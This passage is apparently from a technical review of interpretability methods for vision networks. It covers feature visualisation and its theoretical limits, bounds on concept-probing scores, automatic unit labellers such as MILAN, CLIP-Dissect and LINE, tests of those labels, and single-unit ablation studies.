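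They also find that selecting photographs whose activation exceeds a cut-off introduces a bias. When strong activations are rare, most of the selected photographs are only just above the cut-off, so a slightly different cut-off can change the selection. In a two-dimensional toy example, 1.9% of the samples above the cut-off were within 0.05 of it, compared with 0.8% when they weighted all samples by activation and kept the same average. The effect is small in this example, and it matters less when someone looks only at the nine strongest photographs.

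Geirhos and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run the sanity check on it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) comes closest to meeting this request. Its method starts the search from a photograph instead of random noise, and adds terms that keep the result close to that photograph while the unit's activation rises. The paper reports that the network processes these images "along a natural circuit". This is encouraging, but the network would process a lightly edited photograph much like the original anyway, because the parts that the search leaves alone activate the same units as before. A more informative test would compare the units that respond to the changes with the units that respond to the same feature in other photographs.

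*Sparks of Explainability* evaluates MACO with a plausibility score, which measures how far a picture is from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. This distance means little without the distances to other classes. *Sparks of Explainability* also points out that methods with a learned prior inevitably score well, because the prior forces their pictures to resemble natural images.

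Görgün and colleagues compared pictures of five dog breeds with photographs in a network's second-to-last layer. VITAL's pictures fell in the middle of the right groups of photographs, while those from the Fourier recipe all landed at one point away from any photograph. However, InceptionV1's visualisations had resembled photographs least in the earlier layers, which this comparison doesn't cover. VITAL should also do fairly well in any layer where its loss matches activations to those of photographs, because the check measures much the same thing as the loss. A good score there would be weak evidence, so a fair test would use layers that the loss leaves out. In ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks was enough for good pictures, so the blocks in between could be used for the test.

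### What the highest and lowest activations leave open

The sanity check tested one visualisation method, and a better method might pass. Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a viewer could learn from a perfect method, one that always found the images with the highest and lowest activation and reported both values.

Suppose a unit's input is a single number x between 0 and 1. Here are the activations of two such units, both of which rise steadily between the points shown.

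| x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late riser | 0 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 1 |
| Early riser | 0 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a perfect visualisation gives the same result for both. At x = 0.5, a predicted activation of 0.5 is wrong by 0.494 for either unit, which is almost half the range, and any other single prediction is worse for one of them.

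A viewer who always guesses the midpoint between the two extremes can never be wrong by more than half the range, whatever the pictures show. The theorem says that for many classes of function, no way of using the pictures guarantees anything better. Let D be any rule that turns the two images and their activations into a prediction for every input. For every function f in such a class, there is another function f′ in the class with the same extremes in the same places, for which

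max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

The proof uses a more extreme version of the two units in the table. One function stays at its minimum until the midpoint and the other reaches its maximum by then, so at the midpoint they differ by the entire range.

The next table shows what the extremes guarantee, depending on what the viewer already knows about the unit. The middle column covers both exact predictions and predictions within any chosen error.

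| Known about the unit | Can one predict its activation? | Can one tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It minimises the average loss on some data | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known L | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
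| It is convex (curves upwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Convexity helps a little, because the minimum error that the proof guarantees is then only a quarter of the range. A limit on the slope can help much more. If a function of one input rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and its slope never exceeds 1, it must be a straight line, so the extremes determine it completely. If the limit is 2, the function could stay at 0 until x = 0.5 or reach 1 by then, so the extremes again don't narrow down its value at the midpoint.

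The row for weighted sums of several inputs differs from the earlier example of 3x₁ + 4x₂ because the two searches constrain the image differently. The earlier search limited the length of the image, which made the pixel values proportional to the weights, so the picture revealed them. Geirhos and colleagues instead limit each pixel to the range from 0 to 1, so the search pushes each pixel to one end of its range and the picture doesn't show the sizes of the weights. For example, x₁ and 1 − x₂ can both have their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could make prediction reliable in this case. So a constraint on the image can sometimes make it more informative about the unit as well as more legible.

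### How much this matters for trained networks

The theorem shows that misleading functions exist for every rule, but it doesn't show how often training produces them, which Geirhos and colleagues call an open question. They stress that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so it isn't far-fetched that a network could learn one.

The row about minimising the average loss may not apply to networks trained on photographs, which could be much better behaved. The proof can use any data distribution, and it uses images drawn uniformly from all possible images, nearly all of which are static.

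People did predict responses from synthetic images better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues reply that a viewer's way of reading the images can suit one unit, but that for each such unit there is another on which it fails, and the viewer can't tell which one they have. This is correct, but it would be true of almost any evidence. Two functions can agree on a million photographs and disagree on the next one, and we still learn a lot from the million. The theorem matters in practice because two extreme points are much less evidence than a million photographs. The human experiments support this worry more directly, since scores with synthetic images fell close to chance once the query images were a little less extreme.

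In practice, viewers also have more than two images. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* studies units in InceptionV1 that respond to a contrast between high and low spatial frequencies, roughly fine and coarse detail. It shows several visualisations of such a unit, made with the diversity term, and checks them against photographs from the training set. The contrast appears in every visualisation, and the article argues that if these units also responded to other patterns, the pictures would show signs of them. This inference is reasonable and much better than relying on one picture, but it only covers patterns that activate the unit about as strongly. It does not rule out patterns that activate a unit more weakly, as shaggy carpet does for unit 212.

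Geirhos and colleagues say that their proofs extend to larger sets of images, including natural exemplars. Two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks yet behave very differently even close to those peaks. Showing more strongly activating images therefore doesn't remove the problem, although it may reduce it in trained networks.

Viewers also know some general facts about trained networks, such as that similar photographs tend to produce similar activations. In the table, this corresponds to a limit on the slope. Adversarial examples show that tiny changes to an image can have large effects in ordinary networks, so the true limit for those networks is high. It is probably lower for networks trained to resist such changes, and people found synthetic images of one such network's units easier to use.

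Geirhos and colleagues tested a related prediction that people would find more linear units easier to interpret. They used 84 units of InceptionV1 that Zimmermann and colleagues had already scored for human interpretability. For each unit, they started searches from its 20 most activating photographs and measured the angle between successive gradients, which is zero for a perfectly linear unit. Units with smaller angles at the start of the search tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of −0.36 between angle and score. The correlation was weaker over all 512 steps. A second measure of linearity, the distance of the search path from a straight line, had a correlation of only 0.02 with the scores. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

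These objections don't undermine the practical advice of Geirhos and colleagues, who recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network and suggest hypotheses, and other methods to confirm them. For example, a researcher who sees the fur picture of unit 212 could measure the unit's responses to shaggy carpets, teddy bears and hairless cats. If the carpets and teddy bears activate it and the hairless cats don't, "fur" is a better name than "cat", whether or not the picture was typical. Confirmation matters even more when somebody else supplies the network, because they could have altered its explanations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images.

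### What a score on a dataset guarantees

Concept probing can avoid the problem of the two extremes because it can use activations anywhere in the unit's range. A single measurement at x = 0.5 would distinguish the late riser from the early riser. INVERT's AUC uses information from across the range, but Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold discards most of it.

Probing also gives a weaker kind of guarantee. Yan and colleagues compare labelling a unit to training a network in reverse, because probing looks for a label that fits the unit rather than a network that fits people's labels. In both cases, a good result on a sample of images supports expecting a good *average* result on new images of the same kind. The theorem about extremes requires a small error on every possible image, which no score on a dataset can guarantee.

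Suppose one unit responds only to cats, and another responds to cats but also, at full strength, to fire engines seen from above. If such a view occurs once in 10,000 images, the two units will have nearly the same score for "cat". The score would fairly summarise both units' average behaviour, but it would not help anyone find out what the second unit does when a fire engine passes under a camera on a bridge.

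Even the guarantee about averages can be very loose for rare concepts. For the AUC, Yan and colleagues give the margin between the measured and the true score as

r = √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

where n is the number of images, ρ is the share that contain the concept, and δ is the accepted chance of error. To cover a whole vocabulary at once, one divides δ by the number of concepts. For one class in ImageNet's validation set, n is 50,000 and ρ is 0.001. At 95% confidence for all 1,000 classes together, the margin is about 0.33. A measured AUC of 0.84 would then guarantee a true value of only about 0.51, which is barely above chance. If half of the images contained the concept, the margin would be 0.02. As with IoU, this margin is a worst case.

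Yan and colleagues also simulated how quickly different scores settle as the number of images grows. Accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the concept agree, settled fastest, even for a concept present in only 0.1% of images. That isn't a good reason to use it, because even a precise measurement of accuracy would be almost no help in judging whether the unit detects the concept. The simulated unit was active on 5% of images, including nine tenths of those with the concept, and its true accuracy was 95.08%. A concept that never occurred would have scored 95.00%.

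All these bounds assume that the labelled images are a random sample of the images one wants to know about, so a score on Broden may not hold for street scenes or medical scans. The units that Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled with two datasets show how much the choice of dataset can matter.

Yan and colleagues give the example of a network for chest X-rays with a unit labelled "lung opacity" that responds instead to markings specific to one hospital. If most of the labelled images with opacities came from that hospital, the label could score well, and it would score well again on more images from the same sources. At a hospital without the markings, the unit would stay inactive on images of patients with opacities. The bound would still be correct, because it never covered the second hospital's images. To check the label there, one would have to label a sample of those images and measure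 the score again.

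## Explaining thousands of units: cost, automatic labels and their tests

A person can name unit 212 by looking at its exemplars, thinking of alternatives, and testing them on carpets and hairless cats, but nobody can do this for all 36,864 MLP neurons of the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For whole networks, the effort required per unit largely determines which methods are practical, and researchers have increasingly used other networks both to name units and to check the names.

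### What 10,000 units cost

Suppose a network has 10,000 units and each picture takes 512 steps of activation maximisation. (The numbers here are invented but realistic.) Making one picture per unit then takes 5.12 million forward passes and as many backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about 15 million forward passes. A person who spends one minute on each picture needs another 167 hours.

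Concept probing with 60,000 labelled images takes 60,000 forward passes, because each pass produces the activations of all 10,000 units at once. The program must then score every unit against every concept, which is about 12 million scores for the 1,197 concepts in Broden. Labelling the images beforehand takes people 10,000 hours at ten minutes per image.

| | Synthetic pictures | Natural exemplars | Concept probing |
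|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the network | 5.12 million forward and backward | 60,000 forward | 60,000 forward |
| Looking at pictures | 167 hours | 167 hours | None |
| Labelling images beforehand | None | None | 10,000 hours |

On hardware that runs 1,000 forward passes per second, the synthetic pictures take about four hours and the photographs take one minute. This difference matters little next to the four working weeks people spend looking at pictures. They have to look at new pictures for every network but label the images only once, so with these numbers, labelling the collection takes as much human time as looking at pictures for sixty networks. Researchers who can use Broden don't have to label any images, but a hospital that wanted to probe a network for X-rays probably would.

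One minute per unit also covers only naming the unit, not testing the name. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) puts the cost of the earlier forced-choice study of nine networks at $12,000 or more. That study tested 767 units, at about $16 each, so testing the 10,000 units here would cost about $160,000.

One response is to look at fewer pictures. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) consider it ineffective to visualise every neuron when a network has hundreds of thousands. For each class, their system, *SUMMIT*, counts how often each channel is among the most active for that class's images, and identifies which channels in the previous layer influence it most. It combines these results into a graph and keeps only the most important part, with a feature visualisation and exemplars for each channel. The graph for "tench", a kind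 of fish, includes a channel that seems to respond to hands holding fish, which receives input from channels for scales, fish and people. This is useful because it would not be easy to guess from the class name. But a person still has to name every channel in each graph, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A channel that is rarely among the most active for any class may also not appear in any graph.

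### An automatic substitute for participants

In the forced-choice task, a person decides which of two query images belongs with the strongly activating references. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the person with DreamSim, a network adjusted to match people's judgements of how similar two images are. Their method computes a *machine interpretability score* for each unit as follows.

1. For each query image, compute its average similarity to the strong references and subtract its average similarity to the weak ones.
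2. Subtract the result for the weakly activating query image from the result for the strongly activating one. Call the difference d.
3. Convert d into the probability of a right answer, σ(αd). The constant α controls how quickly the probability rises with d.
4. Average the probability over 20 trials with different images.

Suppose the strong query image has similarities of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the weak query image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then d = (0.6 − 0.3) − (0.35 − 0.45) = 0.4. With an α of 6, the probability of a right answer is 0.92.

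α is the only constant that the researchers fitted to human answers, and they used just 5% of the units for this. The scores nevertheless had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores for single units and 0.98 with the averages for whole networks. The figure for single units is about as high as it could be. Each human score comes from only about 30 people and is therefore noisy, and by the researchers' estimate even a perfect measure would reach only 0.82.

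They also used the score to predict which units people would find easy or hard. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then ran the task with 236 people. People found the high-scoring units easier than random units, and the low-scoring units harder. This is convincing evidence that the score can replace participants in this particular task.

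Zimmermann and colleagues then applied it to over 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that human experiments on this scale would have cost more than a billion dollars. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). Earlier experiments with people had found no such relationship for natural exemplars, but they covered only nine networks, probably too few to reveal it. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50, its average score rose to about 0.93 during the first pass through the training images, then fell as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

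The score has the same weaknesses as the task, though. It normally uses extreme query images, and DreamSim can also answer by elimination if the weak references share an obvious category. Even the untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour, so a score above 0.5 doesn't show that a unit has learned anything. Zimmermann and colleagues would like to train networks to have high scores, but the resulting units could have exemplars that DreamSim rates as similar and still be no clearer to people.

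### Labels written by other networks

Automatic labelling methods name units, which the machine interpretability score doesn't do for any of the 70 million. They usually start from images that activate a unit, as exemplar-based visualisation does, but they return text, as concept probing does.

**MILAN** is designed to describe exemplars as a person would. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues built it in four steps (*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, 2022).

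1. For each unit, they took the 15 images that activate it most and masked everything except the active regions.
2. They showed these regions to people for about 20,000 units from seven networks. Three people per unit described what the regions had in common.
3. They trained a captioning network on the answers, to estimate the probability p(d | E) that a person would give the description d for a set of exemplars E. A small language model learned p(d), the probability that a person would use the description for any unit.
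4. For a new unit, MILAN generates 50 likely descriptions and picks the one with the highest value of log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose that for unit 212 the captioning network gives "animals" a probability of 0.30 and "pointed ears against fur" a probability of 0.25. People use "animals" for 10% of all units and the longer description for 0.1%. MILAN would pick "animals" without the second term, but with it "animals" scores −0.74 and the longer description scores about 0, so MILAN picks the longer one. A much larger λ would also penalise common words such as "the" and produce clumsy sentences.

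On four networks left out of MILAN's training, its descriptions matched people's more closely than Network Dissection's labels did. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. But MILAN described a unit that responds to brass instruments as responding to noodle dishes, and it missed the cupcakes in a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes. Hernandez and colleagues describe these comparisons as a sanity check rather than direct evidence that MILAN is reliable.

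**CLIP-Dissect** (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP instead of descriptions from people. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the text fits the image.

1. Compute how well every word in a vocabulary fits every image in a collection, according to CLIP. This gives a table with one row per image and one column per word.
2. Run the same images through the network to be explained and record the unit's average activation for each.
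3. Choose the word whose column best matches the unit's activations.

The result of step 3 depends on how the match is measured. Oikarinen and Weng found that plain cosine similarity works poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. They use a score that concentrates on images that strongly activate the unit and, like MILAN's, corrects for words that fit many images.

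Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words as CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary. The method's images need no labels, so it avoids the 10,000 hours of labelling. It labelled all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. It was also more accurate than Network Dissection on the output units of a scene classifier (58% against 44%) when both used Broden's images and concepts.

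The choice of images still affects how accurate the labels are. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and measured how close the labels were in meaning to the true class names. The similarity was 0.53 with images from ImageNet and 0.37 with images from CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures. They judged the label a good match for 65.5% of 500 random hidden units, and acknowledge that some labels are too abstract.

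**MAIA** (Shaham and colleagues, 2024) is an agent, meaning that a language model decides which experiments to run. According to *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), this model can also process images and has tools for selecting exemplars, generating new images and editing existing ones. For unit 212, such an agent could look at the exemplars, guess "cat", generate a picture of a shaggy carpet, and revise the guess if the carpet activated the unit, much as a careful researcher would. Zaigrajew and colleagues object that such agents are complex and themselves hard to interpret.

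**LINE** is their simpler alternative, and it repeats a fixed loop.

1. Start a scoreboard for the unit with ten ImageNet classes, the five that activate it most and five random ones.
2. Have a language model read the scoreboard and propose a new concept. If strawberries and cherries score well, for example, it might propose "red fruit".
3. Have an image generator make five pictures of the concept from different angles and in different light.
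4. Run the pictures through the network and enter their average activation on the scoreboard.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then ask the language model for one broader concept that covers the top three. Score it in the same way, and return the best concept on the scoreboard.

LINE is a form of activation maximisation that changes a description instead of pixels, so it can find concepts outside its starting list. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that about a quarter of the concepts it found were missing from predefined vocabularies. In one case, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

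LINE needs no human labour but a lot of computing. It generates five pictures for each of eleven new concepts, which makes 55 pictures per unit, or 550,000 for 10,000 units. If each picture took three seconds, generating them all would take about 460 hours, longer than a person would need to look at one picture of every unit. CLIP-Dissect needs far less computing and would be a better first choice for a whole network, with LINE or an agent reserved for the units that matter most.

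### Testing a label by drawing it

One can compare an output unit's label with the name of its class. Hidden units have no correct name, so *CoSy* tests whether pictures of what the label describes activate the unit.

1. Give the label, such as "cat", to an image generator and make a set of pictures.
2. Run these and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network and record the unit's activations.
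3. Compare the two sets of activations.

One of its two scores is the AUC, the same measure that INVERT uses. Here it is the chance that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control photograph. The other is the mean activation difference:

MAD = (mean for generated pictures − mean for control photographs) / (standard deviation for control photographs)

If the generated cats have an average activation of 3 and the control photographs have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, MAD is 4. The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, whereas MAD also depends on their sizes.

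The researchers checked both scores on output units of four networks. The correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49. The generated pictures activated these units slightly more than real photographs did. So the test works for class names, which an image generator can usually draw well.

The next table shows average AUCs for hidden units near the end of four networks. *CoSy* tested 50 units per network, and Zaigrajew and colleagues later tested 100.

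| Network | MILAN, in *CoSy* | CLIP-Dissect, in *CoSy* | INVERT, in *CoSy* | CLIP-Dissect, in *LINE* | INVERT, in *LINE* | LINE, in *LINE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| ResNet50 (scenes) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

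LINE ranks first, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect are close together, and MILAN is often near chance. When measured by MAD, CLIP-Dissect beat INVERT on five of the six networks in *CoSy*, and LINE was again the best method in its own study. All methods scored worse in earlier layers.

I would not read much into small differences in these scores. For the same layer of ResNet50, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT each scored 0.08 lower in the later study, a drop about as large as LINE's lead over them in that study. The test's design also gives some methods an advantage. INVERT picks the label with the best AUC, which the test also measures, although INVERT computes it on photographs. LINE picks the concept whose generated pictures activate the unit most, and it generates them with Stable Diffusion XL, which is also *CoSy*'s standard generator.

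MILAN's low scores are surprising, because its descriptions had matched people's descriptions more closely than other labels did. *CoSy* attributes much of this to descriptions such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can't easily draw. A unit may respond to white areas, in which case the description is correct but scores badly. However, "similar patterns" would not help a person predict the unit's response either.

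Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how well each label predicts activations on existing images. They correlated the unit's activations with ratings from SigLIP, another image-and-text model, of how well each image fits the label. LINE had the highest average correlation overall, but the averages for individual networks were only between 0.03 and 0.08. On both networks trained on scenes, LINE did worse than Describe-and-Dissect, a method that has a language model summarise captions of the most active regions. LINE's labels can therefore have an AUC of 0.97 while explaining almost none of the variation in a unit's activations. Low correlations are to be expected, because SigLIP's ratings are noisy and most images have nothing to do with any given label, but the gap between the AUC and the correlations is still a reason to ask what the AUC measures.

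### Scores that don't notice a bad label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that most tests of a label compare the unit's activation on each image with the presence of the concept in that image. The tests differ in the score they compute from this comparison. To find out which scores are trustworthy, Oikarinen and colleagues damaged correct labels in two ways.

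- **Missing labels:** they removed the concept from a random half of the images that had it. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
- **Extra labels:** they added the concept to random images until twice as many had it. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal".

A good score should fall in both cases. They tested 18 scores on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed only if it fell noticeably for over 90% of units in every test. The table gives the percentage of real units for which each of several scores fell.

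| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of strongly activating images that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Share of the concept's images that activate the unit strongly | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| AUC, as in INVERT and *CoSy* | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
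| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

Cosine similarity and the F1 score also passed. The F1 score always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, so in practice there are four different options.

The AUC fails because it barely changes when a few examples of a rare concept are left unlabelled. Suppose a unit responds equally to all 50 cats in a collection of 50,000 photographs, and to nothing else. The label "cat" has an AUC and an IoU of 1. If 25 of the cats are black, the label "black cat" has an IoU of 0.5, but its AUC is still 0.9997 because the other 25 cats are a tiny share of the 49,975 photographs without that label. This also explains why very narrow labels tend to do well in INVERT.

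The same problem affects polysemantic units. Unit 4e:55 responds to cats and the fronts of cars, so the label "cat" is too narrow. But generated cats would activate the unit far more than most control photographs do, so *CoSy* could still give "cat" an excellent score.

*CoSy* can't simply switch to a score that passes, because its control photographs may include real cats, which it counts as lacking the concept. A score that ignores a few unlabelled cats is useful there, but it also fails to penalise a narrow label. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining measurements on generated pictures and on existing images labelled by another model. The generated pictures would show whether the concept activates the unit, and the existing images would show how many of the unit's strong responses the concept accounts for.

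Human raters have the opposite problem if they see only a unit's strongest images, as Network Dissection's raters did. They measure the share of those images that fit the label, which is the score that never fell in the extra-labels test. For a unit that responds only to dogs, they would accept "animal" as readily as "dog", because none of the images they see could show that "animal" is too broad.

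Sampling can also make a good scoring method unreliable. Correlation failed the extra-labels test when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on a sample in which half of the images were among those that activated the unit most strongly and half were random. Such samples save money, and researchers have used them to evaluate explanations of language models, but they make correlation behave more like the judgement of raters who see only the most strongly activating images.

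Real mistakes may not resemble random halves and doubles, but Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories. They also compared the scores on units with known labels, where a value of 1 means that every correct pair of unit and label scores higher than every incorrect pair. Correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, the AUC of INVERT and *CoSy* 0.76, and mean activation difference 0.70. The scores that failed the tests are therefore of some use, but they are weak evidence on their own. This limitation applies to most of the rankings of labelling methods above.

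### What the tests can miss

Even a score that passes both tests can be higher for a label that describes only the strongest responses than for one that describes them all. Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs has 100 cats, which activate unit 212 at its full strength of 1, and 300 shaggy carpets, which activate it at 0.6. Nothing else activates it. The table compares the label "cat" with "shaggy texture", which applies to both the cats and the carpets. For IoU, the unit counts as active only on the 1% of photographs that activate it most.

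| Label | AUC | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Shaggy texture | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

The AUC can't separate the labels. IoU is much higher for "cat", because the threshold discards every carpet. Only correlation is higher for the label that would let someone predict the unit's response to a carpet, and only if the collection contains carpets. The labelling methods are also biased towards strong activations. MILAN describes the 15 images that activate the unit most, CLIP-Dissect gives the most weight to strong activations, and LINE looks for the highest average activation. *CoSy* warns that a unit's strongest images may not represent its overall behaviour, but its scores can't show which images activate the unit to 60% of its maximum either.

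Errors by the image generator can make a score too low or too high. If the generator can't draw what a correct label describes, as may have happened with "white areas", the label gets a low score. A wrong label gets a high score if the generated images also contain whatever the unit responds to. Given the label "cow", the generator will probably draw cows in fields, so a unit that responds only to grass would be mistaken for a cow detector. Generating more images would only make the wrong result look more certain. *CoSy*'s checks on output units don't rule this out, because a cow in a field is a good example of the class "cow".

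Zaigrajew and colleagues describe a useful additional test. They use an image generator to remove the labelled concept from a picture, then measure how far the unit's activation falls. If a unit is labelled "cow" and its activation stays high after the cow is removed, the label is wrong. The edit has to leave the rest of the picture, such as the grass, unchanged, so somebody should check a sample of the edited pictures.

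The language model that writes a label has biases, and a test that scores only the labels it proposes can't reveal what it left out. Suppose a unit responds to strawberries and cherries. The language model will probably propose "red fruit", since people often group the two that way in writing. But both are also small, round and shiny. If the unit really responds to small shiny red things, Christmas baubles would activate it too, but nobody would find this out unless the model proposed them. "Red fruit" could still get an excellent score. LINE's last step, which prompts the language model for a broader concept, may strengthen this bias, because the model is given the concepts' names and scores but not the pictures.

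MILAN's captioning model, which learned from people's descriptions, similarly falls back on familiar phrases. This may be why it described brass instruments as noodle dishes. One could measure such biases by constructing a unit with a known but unusual meaning, for example by adding up a network's detectors for red, round and shiny things. One could then count how often each method identifies that meaning with different language models.

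## Whether the unit that is explained affects the network's output

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, which he calls coactivation. It must also have the concept's functional role, meaning that removing or changing the part removes or changes what the concept contributes to the prediction. For example, a unit that represents cats would respond to cats, and removing it would make the network worse at recognising them.

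Feature visualisations and IoU scores bear only on the first condition. Suppose somebody sets every weight leading out of unit 212 to zero. The search for its strongest image still produces the same fur picture, and the score for "cat" is still 0.12, because both depend only on the weights between the pixels and the unit. But the unit can no longer affect any class score. (TCAV's directional derivative does take the later weights into account, though only for very small changes.)

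### How ablation works, and what can go wrong

Ablation tests the second condition. For unit 212 it would go as follows.

1. Run labelled test images through the network and record its accuracy on each class.
2. Fix the unit's activation at a constant value, usually zero, for every image and every position. Leave the rest of the network as it is, without retraining.
3. Run the same images again and record the accuracy on each class.
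4. Subtract the second set of results from the first.

The constant a unit is set to affects how much damage is done. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tried both zero and the unit's average activation on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Using the average did significantly more damage. This may be because many units are inactive on most images. If a unit has an activation of 10 on one image in 20 and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.5. Setting it to 0.5 changes its activation on every image, while setting it to zero changes it on only 5% of them.

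Setting a unit to zero can also damage the network's output when the unit carries almost no information about the image. For example, a unit might have an activation close to 5 on every image, and later layers could have adapted to that constant. Setting the unit to zero could then reduce accuracy on every class.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose the "tabby cat" score is the sum of two cat units, each with an activation of 3 on a certain photograph, and the next best class scores 2. Removing one unit lowers the cat score from 6 to 3, which is still the highest, but removing both lowers it to 0 and changes the prediction. Someone who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the network needs at least one of them to predict "tabby cat" for this photograph.

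### Whether selective units matter more

Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's class selectivity with the CCMAS formula, using the class with the highest average activation. They then removed units one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss on test images rose.

In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage done by removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This relationship came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units again did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

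Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective units, or searching for the inputs that activate them most, may therefore be misleading. This is a fair criticism of treating selectivity as a sign of importance. But a unit that responds to fur would be active for many kinds of animal, so it would have low class selectivity however well it matched the concept "fur". The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for such features. They also measured damage over all classes together, which can hide how badly individual classes were affected.

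### How one class can suffer while overall accuracy hardly moves

When every class has the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops for the individual classes. With 365 classes, a class that loses 50 percentage points lowers overall accuracy by only 50/365, or about 0.14 percentage points.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing a single unit can sharply lower accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and 15 on "bedroom". Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit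 lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. A few classes also improved slightly when a unit was removed, which makes the losses even harder to see in the average.

Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect somewhat, because accuracy on some class will fall after almost any change to the network. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions from the same layer. This reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing single units did, so picking the worst class doesn't fully explain the result.

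How much a class depends on one unit also varies with training. Zhou and colleagues retrained the network with dropout on conv5, which switches off half of the layer's units at random during training. Removing any single conv5 unit then did much less damage, and Network Dissection found fewer interpretable units in that layer. Units in conv4 became more important to individual classes.

Freiesleben isn't convinced by these ablations. He puts the typical loss for a class at around 8%, and expects that removing all 37 units that match "airplane" in ResNet would only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes. But he doesn't test this, and experiments on groups of units give some reason to doubt it. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five units reduced accuracy on the class by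 about 28 points and removing ten reduced it by over 40, while removing the same number of random units had almost no effect.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed whole groups of units from a VGG-16 trained on the same kinds of scene. They first ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on "ski resort". They used training images for the ranking and other images to measure the damage, so the results did not just reflect chance patterns in the training images. The middle column of the table gives accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

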